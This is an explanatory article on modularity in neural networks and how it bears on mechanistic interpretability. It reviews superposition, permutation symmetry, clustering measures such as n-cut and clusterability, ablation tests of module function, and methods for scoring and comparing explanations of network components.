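# Modularity and mechanistic interpretability: what makes the modules of a neural network understandable to people

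## Why separate parts could make a neural network easier to understand

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that studies how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Researchers try to find the internal parts responsible and describe what each one computes. Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into modules, which are groups of components that interact more with each other than with the rest of the system. Many researchers expect a modular network to be easier to explain than one without clear divisions. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) write in *Seeing is Believing* that interpretation "may become much easier" if a network splits into smaller modules.

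Whether splitting a neural network into parts makes it easier to understand depends on what kind of parts the split produces. A cluster of neurons can have almost no connections to the rest of the network and still do a little of everything, while a cluster that does exactly one job may do it in a way that nobody manages to describe. Being separate, having a function and being describable are different properties, and much of the disagreement about modularity comes from confusing them.

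### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Activations vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

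Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Developers often add a penalty on the weights, called a regulariser. The usual ones are the sum of the weights' absolute values (L1) and the sum of their squares (L2), and both push weights towards zero.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back. MLP layers contain ordinary neurons and work on one token at a time. Attention layers contain several attention heads, and each head moves information from one token's stream to another's.

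The heads and layers of a transformer are separate computations, but they share one channel, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that the heads in a layer work independently and that their outputs simply add up. Each head also works in a small subspace (a limited set of directions within the stream), often of 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream of a large model can have tens of thousands. Two heads can therefore write to subspaces that do not overlap. But all later layers can read whatever a head writes, and the stream is crowded because an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, there are about 100 earlier neurons for every dimension available to carry their results. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues expected the stream to be unusually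 hard to interpret.

### Features, circuits and superposition

The practice of studying a network piece by piece owes much to Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), who spent thousands of hours on individual neurons, mainly those of an image classifier called InceptionV1. Their paper, *Zoom In*, proposed that the basic unit of a network is the feature, typically a property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear, that the network represents as a direction in a layer's activations. In the simplest case, that direction is a single neuron. Features and the weights between them form a circuit, a subgraph of the network that researchers propose as the mechanism for some behaviour. For example, one InceptionV1 neuron detects cars, and its incoming weights show that it responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The group also built a replacement for the curve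 detectors, whose weights they set by hand following their own account of the mechanism, and it mimicked the originals to a significant degree.

A circuit doesn't have to be a module, because the definition doesn't require the subgraph to have few links to the rest of the network. The curve detectors, for example, have many small connections to other features.

Researchers check accounts like these with probes and ablations, among other tools. A probe is a simple model, often a linear one, trained to read a chosen property from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Ablation gives better evidence of use, because the researcher removes a component's contribution and sees what goes wrong. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its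 average over many inputs, which is less likely to put the rest of the network into a state that never came up in training.

The main obstacle to reading neurons one at a time appears in the same classifier. The layer after the clean car detector has no car neuron and instead spreads the car feature across several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, because a later layer can still recover which of the two was present as long as cars and dogs do not appear together.

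Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, reproduced the effect in networks small enough to understand completely. They trained one network to represent five features, some more important than others, in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning that each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Sharing dimensions this way causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues write that it is very unclear how far this carries over to real networks. However, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026)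 notes, citing the pigeonhole principle, that some sharing is unavoidable wherever features outnumber neurons.

This makes it hard to divide a network into modules. If the same neurons represent both cars and dogs, no division of the neurons can separate the two. Superposition also makes each part harder to understand. According to the 2020 essay, if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, that single weight amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider one by one.

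### The argument, and a count

Modularity could help because in a fully connected network every neuron can affect every neuron after it, so a researcher studying one piece can't safely ignore the rest. Testing every possible input isn't feasible either. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) pointed out that the volume of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions (the curse of dimensionality), so a person who wants to understand the network over all of them needs a shorter description. The weights can serve as that description because there are finitely many of them, but only if a person can study them in pieces.

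If a network splits into parts that interact only weakly, a researcher can study one part while treating the others as fixed. Once researchers have explained each part and the few links between them, they can combine these explanations into an account of the whole network.

Two adjacent layers of 100 neurons have 100 × 100 = 10,000 connections between them when fully connected. If both layers are divided into four equal groups, and each group in the first layer connects only to its counterpart in the second, each pair of groups has 25 × 25 = 625 connections, and the four pairs have 2,500 in total. This removes three quarters of the connections, and someone studying a single pair has to examine only one sixteenth of the original number.

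The reduction is far larger if one counts combinations instead of connections. If each first-layer neuron is either on or off, a second-layer neuron in the full network could receive 2¹⁰⁰ different patterns, roughly a 1 followed by thirty zeros. In a block, it could receive 2²⁵, about 34 million, which a computer can check one by one. Counting combinations is a better measure of the benefit claimed for separate parts, because the number of parts is only one reason large systems are hard to understand.

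Neither number measures whether the blocks compute anything meaningful. Four blocks filled with random weights would still have 2,500 connections, although they would compute nothing of interest. In a network that recognises both animals and vehicles, each block might do a quarter of the work on both tasks, so a researcher who understood one block would understand only a fragment of each task. A block of 625 connections may also contain many neurons that respond to both dogs and cars.

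The count also assumes perfect isolation, which is rare in trained networks. If 1% of the 7,500 forbidden connections remain, 75 links run between blocks. These might be negligible, but even one link can carry a yes-or-no signal that switches another block's behaviour, and a description of that block on its own can then be wrong half the time. So "weakly interacting" has to mean that the parts have little effect on each other, which is harder to establish than a small number of links.

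### Why ordinary training does not tidy up

Even if a network contains modules, ordinary training does not favor placing each module's neurons next to each other, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. In a network with hidden layer h = σ(W₁x + b₁) and output y = W₂h + b₂, where σ is the activation function, we can reorder the hidden neurons with a permutation matrix P by replacing W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. Because σ acts on each neuron separately, the hidden activations come out in the new order, Pᵀ restores the original order, and y is unchanged.

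Because of permutation symmetry, a layer of n neurons has n! equivalent orderings. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) credits this point to Hecht-Nielsen (1990) and Chen and colleagues (1993). A layer of 100 neurons has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ orderings, and the total for several hidden layers is the product of their counts.

The loss depends only on the outputs, so it is the same for all of these orderings. The L1 and L2 penalties are also the same, since they add up the same weights. Liu and colleagues contrast this with the brain, where a connection between distant neurons needs a longer axon, which takes energy and space and delays the signal. They conjecture that this difference is why brains are so modular and ordinary artificial networks are not. Their training method adds a penalty for connection length.

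Some direct evidence suggests that the order of a network's units carries little information. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) wrote algorithms that reorder the units of one trained network to match another. After aligning two independently trained image classifiers, they could move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other without the loss rising. They also built a counterexample, so this does not hold for every pair of networks. Some designs do fix the order. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) lists linear residual connections and sparse wiring among the things that break the symmetry between orderings.

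Permutation symmetry explains why modules are hard to see, but not why a network might lack them. Shuffling the neurons of the four-block network hides its blocks, but an algorithm that groups neurons by their connections can still recover them. No reordering will separate a network in which everything really does connect to everything. If modules are absent, the more likely reason is that the usual loss and regularisers penalise a weight of a given size equally whether it links neurons within a group or across the network, so nothing in the objective rewards keeping groups apart.

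### Organs, programs and a doubt

People expect neural networks to have parts largely because of analogies with biology and software. Olah and colleagues presented the study of circuits as a kind of cell biology for deep learning. A year later, in *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) looked for larger structures, comparable to a heart or a brain region. The brain is an uncertain model, though, because recent evidence has led some researchers to question how modular it is in structure and function, as Béna and Goodman note in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. In their own experiments on artificial networks, they found that structural separation does not in general guarantee specialised function unless the separation is extreme.

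Software is the closer comparison, because people can understand very large programs. Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled program and its activations to the program's memory. Programmers divide code into functions and libraries so that they can work on one without keeping the others in mind, and it is natural to hope that a network is divided in a similar way.

Software can work without being divided into clean parts. MySQL, a widely used database system, contains a function named row_search_mvcc that runs to more than 1,500 lines and refers to hundreds of variables. It runs in the inner loop of almost every query that fetches data. After some twenty years of pressure to be correct and fast, it works by any ordinary standard, but it has no clean internal boundaries. The easiest way to add a behaviour was often to reuse an existing variable or a combination of two. There is even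 less reason to expect clean boundaries from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, because training tends to strengthen the link to a distant neuron if that neuron carries useful information.

The function row_search_mvcc is a single function inside a storage engine, which is itself a distinct component of MySQL, so the example seems to show only that software can stop being modular below a certain scale. This could still be a problem for interpretability, because the smallest modules of a neural network might be far too large for a person to understand.

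Olah grants that modules help, but he holds that understandable features are what make mechanistic interpretability possible at all, and that modularity may then make it easier. A program written as one giant function would be difficult to follow, but one whose memory did not divide into variables with coherent meanings would be far worse. The MySQL function is some evidence for this view. Engineers can still work on it, in part because its variables have names like set_also_gap_locks, whereas nothing in a neural network comes with a name.

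## How to tell whether a module can be understood

A module is legible if a person can study it apart from the rest of the network, identify what it does, and describe it briefly and correctly. Each requirement has its own test. The module must be separable, meaning that it interacts little with other modules. It must have an identifiable function, meaning that some tasks depend on it and others do not. It must also have a short description that correctly predicts its behaviour on inputs not used to write the description.

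### Measuring separation

Researchers usually measure separability from the weights alone. They treat the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as links. They then divide the neurons into groups and compare the links within groups with the links between groups.

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, used the normalised cut, or n-cut. The strength of a link is the absolute value of its weight, and a neuron's degree is the total strength of its links. The n-cut adds up, over all groups:

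strength of the links leaving the group ÷ total degree of the neurons in the group

An n-cut of zero means no links run between groups. If k groups have no structure, the n-cut is about k − 1. Filan and colleagues used 12 groups, and their untrained fully connected networks had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4, a little below the roughly 11 expected with no structure.

Newman's community-structure measure, usually written Q, comes from network science, where the physicists Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced it. Newman's point, which *Searching for Communities in Bipartite Networks* (2008) quotes, is that a good division has fewer links between groups than chance would produce, which is a stronger condition than having few. Q adds up, over all groups:

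share of all link strength that lies inside the group − (the group's share of total degree)²

The squared term is the share of links that would fall inside the group if someone rewired them at random while keeping every neuron's degree. Q is therefore zero when all the neurons are in a single group, as *Finding community structure in networks using the eigenvectors of matrices* notes. For k equal groups with no links between them, Q approaches 1 − 1/k, according to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Network Modularity*.

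Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, proposed a simpler quantity called clusterability, or C:

C = sum of squared weights inside clusters ÷ sum of all squared weights

They wanted a measure that gradient descent could increase during training, that counted large weights disproportionately, and in which positive and negative weights could not cancel. They also objected that Q assumes links are either present or absent, which is true only of its original form. Newman published a version for weighted links in 2004, which *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (2026) describes.

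A weight matrix might connect four input neurons (columns) to four output neurons (rows). The first two inputs and the first two outputs form one cluster, and the remaining neurons form the other.

```
2  2  1  1
2  2  1  1
1  1  2  2
1  1  2  2
```

Eight weights of 2 lie inside the clusters and contribute 8 × 4 = 32 to the sum of squares. Eight weights of 1 lie between the clusters and contribute 8. So C = 32/40 = 0.8. If all sixteen weights were equal, C would be 8/16 = 0.5, the chance level for two equal clusters. For k equal clusters, the chance level is 1/k.

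Every neuron has degree 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6, so each cluster of four neurons has a total degree of 24. Links with a total strength of 8 leave each cluster, so the n-cut is 8/24 + 8/24 = 0.67. Links inside clusters carry 16 of the 24 units of strength, and the expected share is half, so Q = 0.67 − 0.5 = 0.17.

| Weights and division | n-cut (low is separate) | Q (high is separate) | C (high is separate) |
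|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inside, 1 between, two equal clusters | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| All equal, two equal clusters | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| No links between, two equal clusters | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 by 10, all equal, clusters of 9 and 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.82 |

The last row shows how C can mislead. A 10 by 10 matrix of equal weights has no structure, but if one cluster has nine inputs and nine outputs and the other has the remaining input and output, 82 of the 100 weights fall inside a cluster. C is then higher than for the matrix that has two blocks, while Q and the n-cut both take the values expected when there is no structure. C is informative only when compared with its chance level, and comparisons are safest when the clusters are equal in size and number.

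The other measures have problems too. Filan and colleagues sometimes got n-cuts close to zero because small groups of neurons had effectively disconnected from the network. Those values did not reflect how divisible the bulk of the network was, so they retrained those networks. *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) reports that a Q of about 0.3 to 0.4 tends to go with well-defined groups, but that the highest achievable Q usually grows with network size and can be very high even in random graphs.

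A network with a few large weights and many tiny ones is easy to cut no matter where the large ones are. Shuffling the weights is a good way to control for this effect. Filan and colleagues randomly rearranged each layer's weights 50 times, clustered every shuffled network in the same way as the original, and compared the n-cuts.

The size of a weight is partly arbitrary, a more basic problem that shuffling doesn't solve. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged but can change all of these measures. The measures also ignore activations, so a large weight counts fully even if it comes from a neuron that is almost never active. A more convincing test would change one module's activations and record how much the other modules change.

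### Testing for a function

To find out what a module is for, researchers switch modules on and off, which Golechha and colleagues call ON and OFF interventions. In the ON intervention, they set the activations of every module but one to zero. If the network still does the task, that module is sufficient for it. In the OFF intervention, they set only one module's activations to zero. If the network then fails at the task, that module is necessary for it.

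A module can be necessary for a task without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. If two modules can each recognise trucks on their own, both are sufficient but neither is necessary. If one module finds edges and another uses them to recognise trucks, the network needs both, and neither is sufficient. So there may be no single module responsible for recognising trucks. In one image classifier that Golechha and colleagues trained to have four separate clusters, a single cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, which is the easiest case to interpret.

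Failing the ON test is weak evidence that a module doesn't perform its function. Zero-ablating three of the four modules is a drastic change, and the later layers may fail because of it even if the remaining module worked correctly. Mean ablation reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

An OFF test on one task isn't enough to show specialisation either. If removing a module ruins task 1 and spares task 2, task 1 may just be harder and suffer from any damage. To rule out a difference in difficulty as the explanation, neuroscientists who study brain injuries look for a double dissociation, in which damage to region A impairs task 1 but not task 2, and damage to region B does the reverse.

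Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turned this into a number, the double dissociation index (DDI):

DDI = max( min(Δ₁ˢᵉˡ, Δ₂ˢᵉˡ) − max(Δ₁ᶜᵒˡ, Δ₂ᶜᵒˡ), 0 )

Here Δˢᵉˡ is the drop in accuracy on a task when its own module is removed, and Δᶜᵒˡ is the collateral drop when the other module is removed. The DDI is the smaller Δˢᵉˡ minus the larger Δᶜᵒˡ, so one good module can't make up for a bad one. Suppose that removing A lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points on task 1 and 3 on task 2, while removing B lowers it by 35 on task 2 and 5 on task 1. The DDI is 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30. If removing B also lowered accuracy on task 1 by 35 points, the DDI would fall to zero.

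The DDI approaches 1 for a perfect dissociation, but its maximum is much lower on some tasks. Saha and colleagues trained small recurrent networks (networks that process an input over many time steps) to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, with two possible answers. These networks were right about 87% of the time. Guessing gives 50%, so completely destroying a network's ability to do a task lowers its accuracy by about 37 points, and the DDI can't be much above 0.37. Their average of 0.26 across ten networks is therefore a stronger result than it would be if the DDI could reach 1.

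The modules in that experiment were subspaces of the activations that Saha and colleagues found by optimisation. A flexible enough search might produce a spurious dissociation, so they ran two controls. Random subspaces with the same amount of stretching and distortion gave an average DDI of 0.0009, and repeating the search with shuffled answers gave 0.010. Controls like these matter whenever researchers search for modules instead of fixing them in advance.

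In the same networks, probes and ablations led to different conclusions. A linear regression found one direction in the activations that predicted the strength of the motion evidence well (R² of 0.77, where 1 is perfect) and another that predicted colour almost as well. But removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

### Testing a description

To predict how a module will respond to a bus, a person needs a description of what the module responds to, not just the knowledge that it is necessary for recognising trucks. Such a description can be wrong by being too narrow or too broad.

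*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates both errors with a neuron that is active for pets. The test set has pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active for the first three.

| Description | Recall: share of activating pictures that fit | Precision: share of fitting pictures that activate | Overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
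| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Overlap, or intersection over union, is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these. The overlap column is the only one where "pet" has the top score to itself, because "animal" ties with it on recall, and "dog" and "cat" tie with it on precision.

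According to Oikarinen and colleagues, the most common way to check a description of a neuron is to show people the inputs that activate it most strongly and ask whether the description fits them. This measures only recall, so it can't penalise a description for being too general. They ran two sanity checks on 18 ways of scoring descriptions, randomly deleting half of the correct labels in one and adding extra labels in the other. A reliable score should drop in both cases. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. They regard passing as necessary but not sufficient for a score to be good.

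These scores compare a description with a neuron's activations. But a module can be active without affecting the output, so a description should also predict the module's effect. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) describes such a test for single weights in language models, and the same procedure would work for a module. In this test, the description is a short computer function that returns true at each position in a text where the component should matter and false elsewhere.

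Suppose a model has a loss of 3.00 on some text, and removing a module everywhere raises it to 3.10. Someone proposes that the module matters just after an opening quotation mark. To test this, we restore the module only at those positions, and the loss falls to 3.02. That undoes 80% of the increase, so the recovery is 0.8. We then restore the module everywhere except those positions, and the loss falls only to 3.09. That undoes 10% of the increase, so the inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, here 0.8. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim required a score of at least 0.75.

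The description "this module matters at every token" scores even higher, a perfect 1, because restoring the module everywhere undoes all the damage and restoring it nowhere undoes none. But a person who learned this description would know no more about where the module matters, and it would get the same score for any other module. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore reject every description that holds at more than half of the positions.

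That cut-off is rather blunt. A module that tracks the position of each word in a sentence might matter at every token, and it would fail the test even if researchers understood it completely. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim only claim to test statements of when a component matters, which don't explain what it does. A useful description of a module that matters at every token would have to predict how the output changes.

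Researchers have to compute any score on inputs they did not use to write the description. Otherwise, they may describe accidents of the sample. In Pythia-70m, a small language model with ordinary dense weights, 12% of the sampled weights had a description that passed on the text used to write it, but only 0.4% had one that passed reliably across ten fresh samples.

### How the requirements come apart

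Blocks of random weights can get perfect separation scores even though they compute nothing of interest. For example, if the 4 by 4 matrix had random numbers in its two blocks and zeros everywhere else, C would be exactly 1 and the n-cut would be 0, but switching off a block wouldn't hurt performance on any task.

A specialised module may have no short description that predicts its outputs. For example, a network might memorise random four-digit codes for 10,000 names, all in one module. Turning that module off would stop the network recalling any code but affect nothing else, and the network could still recall every code with only that module on. "Returns the code for a name" is a good label for the module's function, but it doesn't help anyone predict the code for a given name. Predicting all the codes would require the whole list, which can't be shortened because the codes are random.

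A description can also be short, plausible and false. Suppose a module is active for every dog photograph in a collection and for no others, so "detects dogs" gets a perfect overlap score. If all the dogs were photographed on lawns and no other picture includes grass, "detects grass" gets the same score. Photographs of dogs on sofas and of empty lawns would distinguish the two descriptions, but more photographs from the same source would not. New inputs have to differ from the old ones in ways that would expose a wrong description.

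People can also describe some parts well even though they aren't separable, such as the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Separation makes a part easier to study but isn't required for understanding it. Counting it as a requirement for a legible module is therefore a choice, made because a description of an entangled part can stop being true when something changes elsewhere in the network.

### Module size

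All these results depend on how large the modules are. If the whole network counts as one module, C is 1 and the module is necessary and sufficient for everything the network does, but describing it still means describing the whole network. If each neuron is its own module, some modules may have short descriptions, but there are many modules and nearly all interactions are between them.

For modules of intermediate size, making each one smaller increases the number of possible interfaces. Four modules form 6 pairs that might interact, and 100 modules form 4,950. But with only four modules, each is too large for a person to read directly, even in a small language model. In GPT-2 small, the matrix leading into an MLP layer has 768 × 3,072 weights. If it were divided into four equal, perfectly isolated blocks, each block would still have 192 × 768 = 147,456 weights.

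There is no accepted way to choose the number of modules. Golechha and colleagues call their choice of four clusters arbitrary and recommend choosing according to the task, possibly after trying several values. Filan and colleagues used 12 and got similar results with 4, 7 and 10, but not with 2. The choice also affects tests of function. A module that handles a narrow part of chemistry could look unspecialised if the researcher only compares organic with inorganic questions. Golechha and colleagues say that specialisation might exist at a level of granularity they didn't examine, and a negative result on a fixed list of tasks can't rule this out.

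### When two explanations count as the same

Two researchers may describe the same module differently, and both descriptions may pass every test. Sometimes the descriptions differ only in wording, but sometimes the researchers have proposed different mechanisms, so a criterion for telling these cases apart is useful.

An explanation that predicts a module's outputs may still be wrong about how the module works. A network can check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once by sorting the list and comparing it with 1, 2, 3 and so on, or by looking for duplicates. Both methods give the same answer for every list of ten numbers in that range, but only the first produces a sorted list inside the network that a researcher could alter.

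Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two explanations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Listing every implementation is impossible, so they estimate equivalence by sampling. They alter components of a model that play no part in the behaviour, which gives variants with the same explanation. They then check whether a variant's internal representations are closer to those of the model it came from than to those of a second model. The score, which they call congruity, is 1 if neither model's variants tend to be closer to one model than the other, and 0 if the variants are always closer to the model they came from.

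The test on the list-checking task used six hand-written algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 variant networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. This suggests that explanations can be the same to different degrees, and that two sorting algorithms share part of their explanation.

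The method also gave sensible results for language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier work found that GPT-2 models and Pythia models use different circuits for this, and congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models scored unexpectedly high against particular GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why. More importantly, congruity doesn't show what the shared explanation is, so two models could score 1 even if nobody understands either of them.

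Whether two explanations match also depends on their level of detail. Under Sun and Toneva's definitions, a circuit counts as an explanation of itself, which is perfectly accurate but of no use to a reader. At the other extreme, an explanation can treat the entire model as a single step from input to output. Sun and Toneva cite a result by Méloux and colleagues (2025) that one circuit can fit several explanations and one explanation can fit several circuits. Two explanations at different levels of detail can therefore both be correct, so anyone who claims to have found the explanation of a module needs to specify the level.

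### What a machine can check and what it can't

Computers can handle separability almost entirely. Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is computationally intractable for large networks, but spectral clustering, which Filan and colleagues used, finds a good approximation from the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the weights. A person only has to choose the number of groups. Computers can also run the ON and OFF interventions, but a person has to supply a list of tasks with correct answers, and any function missing from the list will go unnoticed. Golechha and colleagues suggest automatic detection of subtasks as future work.

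Descriptions used to need the most human labour, but this work is increasingly automated. In Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's pipeline, a language model writes 100 candidate descriptions for each weight and a program scores them, with no manual inspection. Oikarinen and colleagues list other automated methods, including one in which a language model predicts a neuron's activations from its description.

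These pipelines measure how well a description predicts what a module does, but a description can predict well and still be of no use to a person. Some of the functions in Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's study are simple conditions, such as a word that follows a quotation mark, while others are literal lists of tokens. A list with hundreds of entries could pass every automatic check and leave a reader with no idea what the entries have in common. The direct way to test whether people can use a description is to give it to them, show them new inputs, and see whether they can predict what the module will do.

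## Modules found in ordinarily trained networks

Developers usually train neural networks without rewarding separation between parts, but modules might form anyway. Whether researchers find them depends a lot on what they think modules are made of. In most networks studied so far, groups of neurons are only slightly more separate from each other than would be expected by chance. Some of the same kinds of network look clearly modular when researchers divide up the weights, or directions in the activations, instead of the neurons.

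### Clusters of neurons

The main studies of neuron clusters come from Filan and colleagues. An early version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), covered small fully connected networks, and the 2021 paper added larger image classifiers. Both use spectral clustering to divide the graph of a network's weights. If A is the matrix of link strengths and D is the diagonal matrix of the neurons' degrees, the algorithm computes

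L = I − D⁻¹A

and takes the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector has one entry per neuron, so together they give every neuron k coordinates. If the network consisted of k disconnected pieces, all the neurons in a piece would have identical coordinates. In a real network, strongly linked neurons tend to have similar coordinates, and a standard algorithm called k-means sorts them into k groups.

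In their main experiments, Filan and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). After training each network normally, they pruned it, deleting weights as training continued until 90% were gone. They also trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels, to see whether clusters would form when there was nothing meaningful to learn.

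| Training data | n-cut before pruning | n-cut after pruning | Average n-cut of shuffled copies after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10.02 | 8.88 | 9.18 |
| Digits, with dropout | 9.97 | 8.35 | 9.25 |
| 60,000 random images, never learned | 10.29 | 9.34 | 9.33 |
| 3,000 random images, memorised | 10.09 | 8.75 | 9.15 |

Untrained networks had n-cuts of about 10.3. Training on digits lowered the n-cut by about 0.3, and pruning lowered it by another 1.1. Shuffled copies of the pruned network averaged 9.18, only about 0.3 higher than the pruned network itself, so most of the effect of pruning has little to do with how the network arranged its weights. With dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, this gap was three times as large. That is a little surprising, since dropout might be expected to make each neuron depend on many others. Filan and colleagues don't have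 an explanation for it.

The random images show that gradient descent doesn't produce clusters on its own. With 60,000 images the network never learned the labels, and its n-cut stayed at the untrained level until pruning, then matched that of the shuffled copies. Training for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 20 made no difference. With 3,000 images the network memorised every label, and its n-cut fell about as far as on real digits. Clusters therefore seem to come from learning, but memorising noise is enough. This weakens the case that each cluster has a meaningful function, because random labels have no subtasks to divide up.

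Dividing an n-cut by the number of clusters gives the probability that a link followed from a randomly chosen cluster leads out of it, where stronger links are more likely to be followed. For the digit networks, this probability falls from about 86% before training to 74% after pruning. Most of a typical cluster's link strength therefore still goes to other clusters, and the 2020 version describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Golechha and colleagues also measured low clusterability in ordinary networks.

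The results are less consistent for other networks. After pruning, small convolutional networks, which process images with filters that slide across the picture, were no easier to divide than their shuffled copies. Six larger classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies, but the differences were sometimes tiny, such as 4.13 against 4.19 for ResNet-50. Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut, 2.91, but its shuffled copies averaged 2.94, so nearly all of its separation comes from how its designers wired it. Pruned digit networks trained with an L1 penalty were harder to divide than their shuffled copies, with n-cuts averaging 10.06 against 2.72.

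Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they put two digits in each picture. In one dataset the two digits always matched and the network had to name them, while in the other they were drawn at random and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. The second task should favour separate processing of each half. As predicted, the pruned networks were more clusterable than their shuffled copies by 0.72 on the sums and by only 0.11 on the matching digits. With pictures of clothing, the corresponding differences were closer together, at 0.41 and 0.35. The team also predicted that networks trained both to recognise digits and to count vertical lines would be easier to divide than networks trained on only one of these tasks, but the n-cuts of the networks trained on both fell between those of the other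 two groups.

The 2020 version tested what the clusters do by dividing a clothing classifier into 10 clusters and switching off one cluster's neurons in one layer at a time. It counted a group of neurons as important if the group made up at least 5% of its layer, and if removing it lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point and by more than removing any of 100 random groups of the same size. Some groups met all three criteria, so the clusters aren't arbitrary, although many others were too small or made little difference.

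The same study then removed important groups in pairs. If an earlier group X stops mattering once a later group Y is gone, the study takes this as evidence that X sends its information to Y. But the same pattern would appear if a third group needed both X and Y. Since the experiments measured only overall accuracy, they can't show what any group computes. The study says it provides "almost no understanding of the specific function of 'modules'".

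### Weights that serve one function

Researchers who use clustering first find separate parts of a network and then look for the function of each part. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) instead chose a function first and then searched for the weights that perform it. They searched for weights rather than neurons because two computations can pass through the same neuron and still use different weights. They described neurons as more like wires connecting the weights that do the computing.

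Their method freezes a trained network and learns a mask that keeps or deletes each weight. Each weight starts with a 90% probability of being kept. The algorithm repeatedly samples a mask, measures the loss on the chosen task, and adjusts the probabilities. A penalty lowers the probabilities of weights that don't help. At the end, the weights with a probability above one half form the module. The mask can't rescale weights, since that could change what the network computes.

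Csordás and colleagues looked for specialisation, where different functions use different weights, and reuse, where a network uses the same weights each time it needs the same function. They tested specialisation with networks that add or multiply two numbers, depending on an extra input. The two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, and multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When a feedforward network kept only its addition weights, it tended to add even if the input specified multiplication. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, usually gave invalid answers instead, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

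In the test of reuse, networks had to compute two separate sums, a + b and c + d, each modulo 100. Both the LSTM and the feedforward network learned addition twice, although each could in principle have learned one adder and used it for both pairs. With only the weights in the mask for the first pair, the LSTM scored 100% on that pair and 1% on the other, which is chance. Deleting those weights and keeping the rest had the reverse effect, with 2% on the first pair and 100% on the second. The feedforward network gave a similar but less clean result of 20% and 94%.

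The two adders are excellent modules by the tests of separation and function. However, having two makes the network harder to explain than it needs to be, because a researcher who understands one adder cannot assume that the other works the same way. Networks trained on a series of digit tasks, each with its own rearrangement of the pixels, also reused little. The later layers could have served every task, but the networks shared few weights until they ran out of free ones. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is difficult because a standard network has no separate mechanism for routing data. The same weights have to move a number to the adder and transform it, and to share one adder, the network would have to learn to deliver both pairs of numbers in the same format.

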